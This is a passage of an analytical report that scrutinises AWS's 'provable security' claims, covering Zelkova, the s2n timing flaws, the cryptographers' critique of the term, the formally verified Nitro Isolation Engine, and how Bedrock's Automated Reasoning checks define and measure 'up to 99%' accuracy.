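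UCL quotes a Goldman Sachs developer, who talks about faster feedback for programmers. Coinbase and the University of Notre Dame praise Amazon Inspector, a security scanner that uses Tiros, but do not mention reasoning over networks. UCL states that the tools "have helped customers avert security breaches", but does not describe one. The quotations show that large, cautious firms found the products useful. They are much weaker evidence that customers understood the proofs or chose AWS because of them.

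Cook made that stronger claim in his July 2018 talk. AdaCore quotes his explanation that customers had no proofs in their own data centres. The article that accompanied the talk calls customers' reaction "overwhelmingly positive", both anecdotally and in numbers. Its figure is a ten-thousandfold rise in calls to the reasoning tools during 2017, but those calls came from AWS's own services. The rise shows that AWS was building the tools into its products, and a customer whose bucket settings went through Zelkova may never have heard of it.

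### Praise from the trade

High Scalability, a website for people who build large computer systems, covered the same talk enthusiastically. Its writer found Google's and Microsoft's explanations of their cloud security about as useful as advice to eat well and exercise, and thought AWS had something more interesting. But the writer also called the work "still a band-aid on a 20th century software production process", and believed that reliable security would require people to stop writing programs by hand. The writer was criticizing how the industry makes software, and did not question whether AWS had proved what it said.

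AdaCore praised AWS for investing in formal verification to "radically eliminate some security problems". The word "some" makes this more careful than much of AWS's own advertising. AdaCore develops SPARK, a tool for verifying source code, and says in the same post that it is eager to support the approach through its own investment. It stands to benefit if AWS persuades buyers that proofs are worth having.

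Galois has an even closer interest, having worked with AWS since 2015. Its *The Impact of Provable Security* uses AWS's phrase as a name for Galois' own work. It first defines the phrase modestly, as a way to guarantee that "particular security flaws cannot happen", but later says that "no matter what input we choose, the system is secure" and that "We'll never be surprised by what the program does."

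Yet one of the examples in Galois's post is the HMAC code in s2n, where Ronen and colleagues found a timing flaw that did surprise people. Galois explains elsewhere in the post that a proof compares code with a specification, but a reader who remembers only the slogan won't understand that limit.

The phrase has since appeared in commentary on AI agents. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reports that John Furrier, one of Cook's interviewers in 2019, thinks businesses need provable security before agents can become the cloud's new customers.

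### The cryptographers' quarrel

Cryptographers were arguing about the term "provable security" before AWS adopted it. Their proofs usually use a method called reduction. If an encryption scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the proof shows how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into one that factors such numbers. So if nobody can factor them in a reasonable time, nobody can break the scheme in a reasonable time either.

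How much this guarantees depends on the cost of the conversion. If an attack takes T steps, the conversion multiplies the work by c, and the hard problem needs at least S steps, then

T ≥ S / c

Suppose S is 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any computer. If c is close to 1, breaking the scheme is about as hard as solving the underlying problem. If c is 2⁶⁰, the proof guarantees only 2⁶⁸ steps, which a rich attacker might manage. The scheme may be much stronger, but the proof doesn't show it.

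Many leading cryptographers regard such proofs as a great advance. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, in a well-known textbook, cite them as the main reason to say cryptography has gone from an art to a science. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes disagree. On a University of Waterloo page introducing their "Another Look" papers, they call the term "provable security" misleading.

They object that an "alarming number" of the proofs, including influential ones, turned out to be wrong, which they blame partly on pressure to publish and hurried refereeing. Other proofs assume that a contrived problem nobody has studied is hard, and sometimes that problem is so close to the original question that the argument is circular. Researchers also recommend key sizes as if c were small when it is enormous.

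Koblitz and Menezes's remaining objections would hold even for a correct proof. A theorem depends on a definition of security, and experts disagree about the right definitions. Attackers find routes that the definition ignores, such as timing. Designers may even weaken a scheme by removing a feature because the proof doesn't need it. Koblitz and Menezes object to the "misleading hype" around proofs in cryptography, not to using proofs, and would like cryptographers to drop the terms "proof of security" and "provable security".

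Chapman and colleagues write that researchers now routinely publish formal specifications and security proofs in languages such as EasyCrypt, which lets a computer check the argument. Machine checking should catch the faulty arguments that Koblitz and Menezes complain about, but it can't establish whether factoring is hard or whether the definition of security is the right one. In slides from 2020, AWS recommends machine-checked security proofs for its own cryptography and lists "security proofs" separately from "formal verification". So AWS also does provable security in the cryptographers' sense, which makes its broader use of the name more confusing.

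Koblitz and Menezes were criticising academic cryptography, and several of their points don't apply to AWS. Zelkova's result about a bucket doesn't rest on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard, and no inefficient conversion weakens it. The risk of a false proof is also different, because the result comes from a solver, not from researchers rushing to meet conference deadlines. Barbosa and colleagues warn that solvers are large, complex and fast-changing programs, which is why they want certificates.

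The objection about definitions applies to AWS almost unchanged. AWS has to decide what it means for a bucket to be public, just as a cryptographer has to decide what it means for a scheme to be secure. The objection about unmodelled attacks also applies, as the timing flaws in s2n showed.

Their warning about designing for the proof has a parallel in AWS's decision not to copy OpenSSL's timing defence into s2n. AWS declined to add a protection rather than removing one, and verification wasn't its only reason. But it left the defence out partly to keep the program provable, even though the proof didn't cover the attack that the defence would have made harder.

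Koblitz and Menezes criticize hype and ask for "humility and realism" in what cryptographers tell the public about security. Cook's definition, that AWS can prove specific properties of its systems, probably meets that standard, but the "absolute assurance" in Rungta's abstract does not.

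## How has AWS extended the claims to server isolation and AI output?

AWS customers share physical machines and rely on AWS to protect their data from one another. The software responsible, the hypervisor, divides one computer into several virtual machines for different customers. In December 2025, AWS announced that it had verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new part of its hypervisor. By June 2026, customers could use it on all servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS now features the proof on its provable-security webpage.

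AWS's older hypervisor also ran device drivers and the company's business logic, which made it hard to verify. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers moved the isolation work into a small separate program. The rest of the hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine is created, what resources it gets and when it runs. But it can no longer access customers' data directly and must go through the engine, which checks every request. This is a sensible way to make a proof feasible, because a bug in the large unverified part shouldn't expose anyone's data if the small verified part works.

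### What AWS proved about the engine

The engineers used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Unlike an SMT solver, it lets people construct a long argument themselves and checks each step. The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced the work to researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and to 330,000 by the product's release. That is about the scale of seL4, which first showed that people could verify a realistic operating system.

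Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what AWS has proved:

- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Functional correctness: every verified operation does what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the engine never runs into an error that would stop it.
- Memory safety: the same kind of property that AWS proved for its boot code.

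Confidentiality is the hardest of these to put into mathematics. Amazon Science explains AWS's definition with two tiny machines, each with one public and one private register (a slot that holds a number). An observer sees only the public registers, so if those match, the observer can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 only for some private values. If the public registers now differ, the observer has learned something about the private ones.

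AWS has to prove that this never happens. If s ≈ t means that the observer can't distinguish state s from state t, then every step the engine takes must satisfy

s ≈ t ⇒ step(s) ≈ step(t)

The definition exempts information that a virtual machine has permission to release. The definition is much better than "absolute assurance", because an expert can tell from it what would count as a failure.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. According to Saidi, it covers the core requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, from the verification team, say it also covers power management, some utility requests and part of the code that handles faults. They still have to verify the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals to a virtual machine. PCI devices matter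 for isolation because many can read and write memory directly.

Some of AWS's descriptions are broader than that. Mulligan told researchers that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi writes that the isolation properties hold "across all possible system behaviors", but later limits this to events "covered by the verification". In a slide from *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) goes further and explains functional correctness as "No logical errors in isolation enforcement", though the specification itself could contain a logical error.

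The result also assumes that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, are correct. Neither Saidi nor Amazon Science mentions leaks through timing or the processor's cache, the kind that Ronen and colleagues found in s2n, though both refer readers to a white paper for the assumptions. The listed properties also don't guarantee that a customer's machine will keep running. The unverified part of the hypervisor still does the scheduling, so a bug there could stall the machine without exposing its data.

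### Who has checked the isolation proof?

Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. AWS has already released AutoCorrode, the library of proof tools used for the work, so outsiders can study the method.

Wilson's slides, titled in part "The Nitro Isolation Engine: Provable Security", include one on "Independent Validation of Our Claims". On it, Wilson warns that claims without assurance are "veneer security" and lists two documents, AWS's own white paper on the engine and a 2023 review of the wider Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group. Neither is an independent check of the proof, since AWS wrote the white paper and NCC did its review two years before AWS announced the engine. According to an AWS post, NCC examined claims about access by the cloud provider's employees, including whether administrative interfaces required authorization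 and kept logs.

Saidi also calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". Columbia Engineering had described its SeKVM, presented in 2021, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, and Mulligan names SeKVM among AWS's inspirations. Amazon Science claims only that AWS's is the first in a commercial cloud, which is easier to defend. The trade press has mostly repeated the strong version. InfoQ (2026), for example, wrote that the engine "provides mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines".

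### Proving a chatbot right

A year before the engine, AWS had applied the language of proof to AI output, which is much less precise than a hypervisor. Companies use its Bedrock service to run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which sometimes state falsehoods fluently. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate and added that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy".

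In an interview that week, published alongside news of the product in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Rungta repeated the older promise about blocking public access to S3 buckets. But a bucket policy is already written in a formal language with fixed rules, while a chatbot's answer is in English, so a person or a program has to translate it before a solver can use it.

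According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models each translate the question and answer into the same logic. An SMT solver then tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

AWS gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave:

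(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

A full-time employee who has worked there for 18 months asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The models translate this as isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver proves that the last statement follows from the others and the rule, and the service returns "valid".

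Suppose instead that the employee has worked there for 18 *weeks*, and the models still write tenureMonths = 18. The solver gets the same formula, finds the same valid proof and approves a wrong answer. AWS warns customers that if they describe the variable only as "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to convert two years into 24 months.

The rule itself can also be wrong. If a later page of the handbook excludes temporary staff and the service misses it, the solver will approve leave for a temp. Even the rule as AWS writes it makes some staff eligible without excluding everyone else. If the chatbot promised leave to someone who had worked there for six months, the rule would neither prove nor forbid it, so the service would return "satisfiable", not "invalid".

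AWS acknowledges in its manual that translation "may contain errors" and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound. As a safeguard, the service compares the models' translations and by default requires all of them to agree. This catches random errors, but not a misreading that all the models share. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives another example of a bad approval. The service might pass "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

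The solver can still catch errors that language models miss. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, describe a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, tax and discounted credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the senior price is $35.75, but buying 15 credits lowers the total to about $35.34, even though using them shrinks the discount. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models accepted the wrong answer, while the solver found the combination that refuted it.

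### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) claims "provable assurance" and the accuracy figure in its title, but doesn't name a test or dataset. A shorter AWS notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs".

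Three months later, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" above 99% in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Another version of the paper, by An and colleagues, gives the details. This is the closest published result to AWS's advertised figure, but AWS hasn't said that it is the source.

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. An and colleagues borrow the word for a rate:

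soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents, and altered some of the correct answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory ones. This gave them 377 valid examples and 186 invalid ones. They ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Ten of these were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%.

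A program that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, which An and colleagues acknowledge "rewards abstention". The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its verdicts were right 42.4% of the time, while approving every answer would have been right 67% of the time.

An and colleagues ran other methods on the same examples. One had a language model judge each answer three times and accepted the answer only if the model approved it every time. They also ran SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between a model's responses, and LINC, which translates text into logic, as AWS's product does.

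| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Language model, three votes | 30 | 366 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 10.8% | 93.0% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

AWS's product let through a third as many wrong answers as the voting language model, but also approved fewer than half as many correct ones. LINC let through even fewer wrong answers, but failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. An and colleagues defend the trade-off because a false promise of a refund can cost a company money, while an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a human. They chose soundness because customers wanted to know how often a request would end in a wrong approval. Someone who has received an approved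 answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which on this test was about one in 18.

The service had no human help with these policies. In a separate trial on Ryanair's refund rules, people spent several hours correcting the automatic translation. For example, it had included a broad rule that passengers who didn't travel get no refund, but missed an exception for people denied boarding. After the corrections, soundness rose from 96.8% to 100%, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had 62 cases, only 18 of which should have failed, and the team had already used some of them while making the corrections.

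Outsiders can't rerun the main test, because AWS hasn't published its altered version of ConditionalQA. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models actually make.

### "Prove" and "99%" in one breath

In February 2026 Vogels published an interview with Cook, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, on All Things Distributed. Cook said that the product lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs", and in the next sentence that it can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". Because a valid proof has no error rate, the percentage can only describe the whole process, including the translation by language models, while "prove" fits only the solver's part.

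Cook seems well aware of the difficulty. Asked about the biggest challenges, he first named "getting autoformalization right", which means automatically translating ordinary language into logic. Second, he said that people struggle to agree on what rules mean, and that this had happened inside Amazon over the details of AWS's own policy language.

The advertising didn't become more cautious. A blog post from that April promises "provably correct, auditable results"; HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school, reposted it as *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the claim of "up to 99% accuracy".

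Press reaction to the preview had been mixed. The headline of TechRadar's *AWS has a new tool that wants to stop AI hallucinations* added "for good", though the article describes reducing them. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, experts cautioned that the tool wouldn't prevent every hallucination. The consulting firm PwC called it "a breakthrough in responsible AI", but PwC was AWS's launch collaborator and so hardly neutral.

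Nobody outside AWS appears to have published a test of the product, but researchers have discussed the weak point in the general method. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, notes that the reliability of such checks depends on the translation into logic. It cites work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. A customer who looked only at verdicts would never notice these errors.

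AWS lists further limits in its manual. The service works only in English and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It also returns its findings but never blocks an answer itself, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with them.

Cook's claims about AI-written code are more credible, because code already has a precise meaning. He says in the interview that AWS applies its existing proof tools to changes AI agents make to its systems. Its security team also runs an analysis across Amazon to ensure that "all data at rest is encrypted" and "credentials are never logged". A single logged password would disprove the second claim. Cook doesn't say how much of Amazon's code the analysis covers, or what it assumes about the rest.
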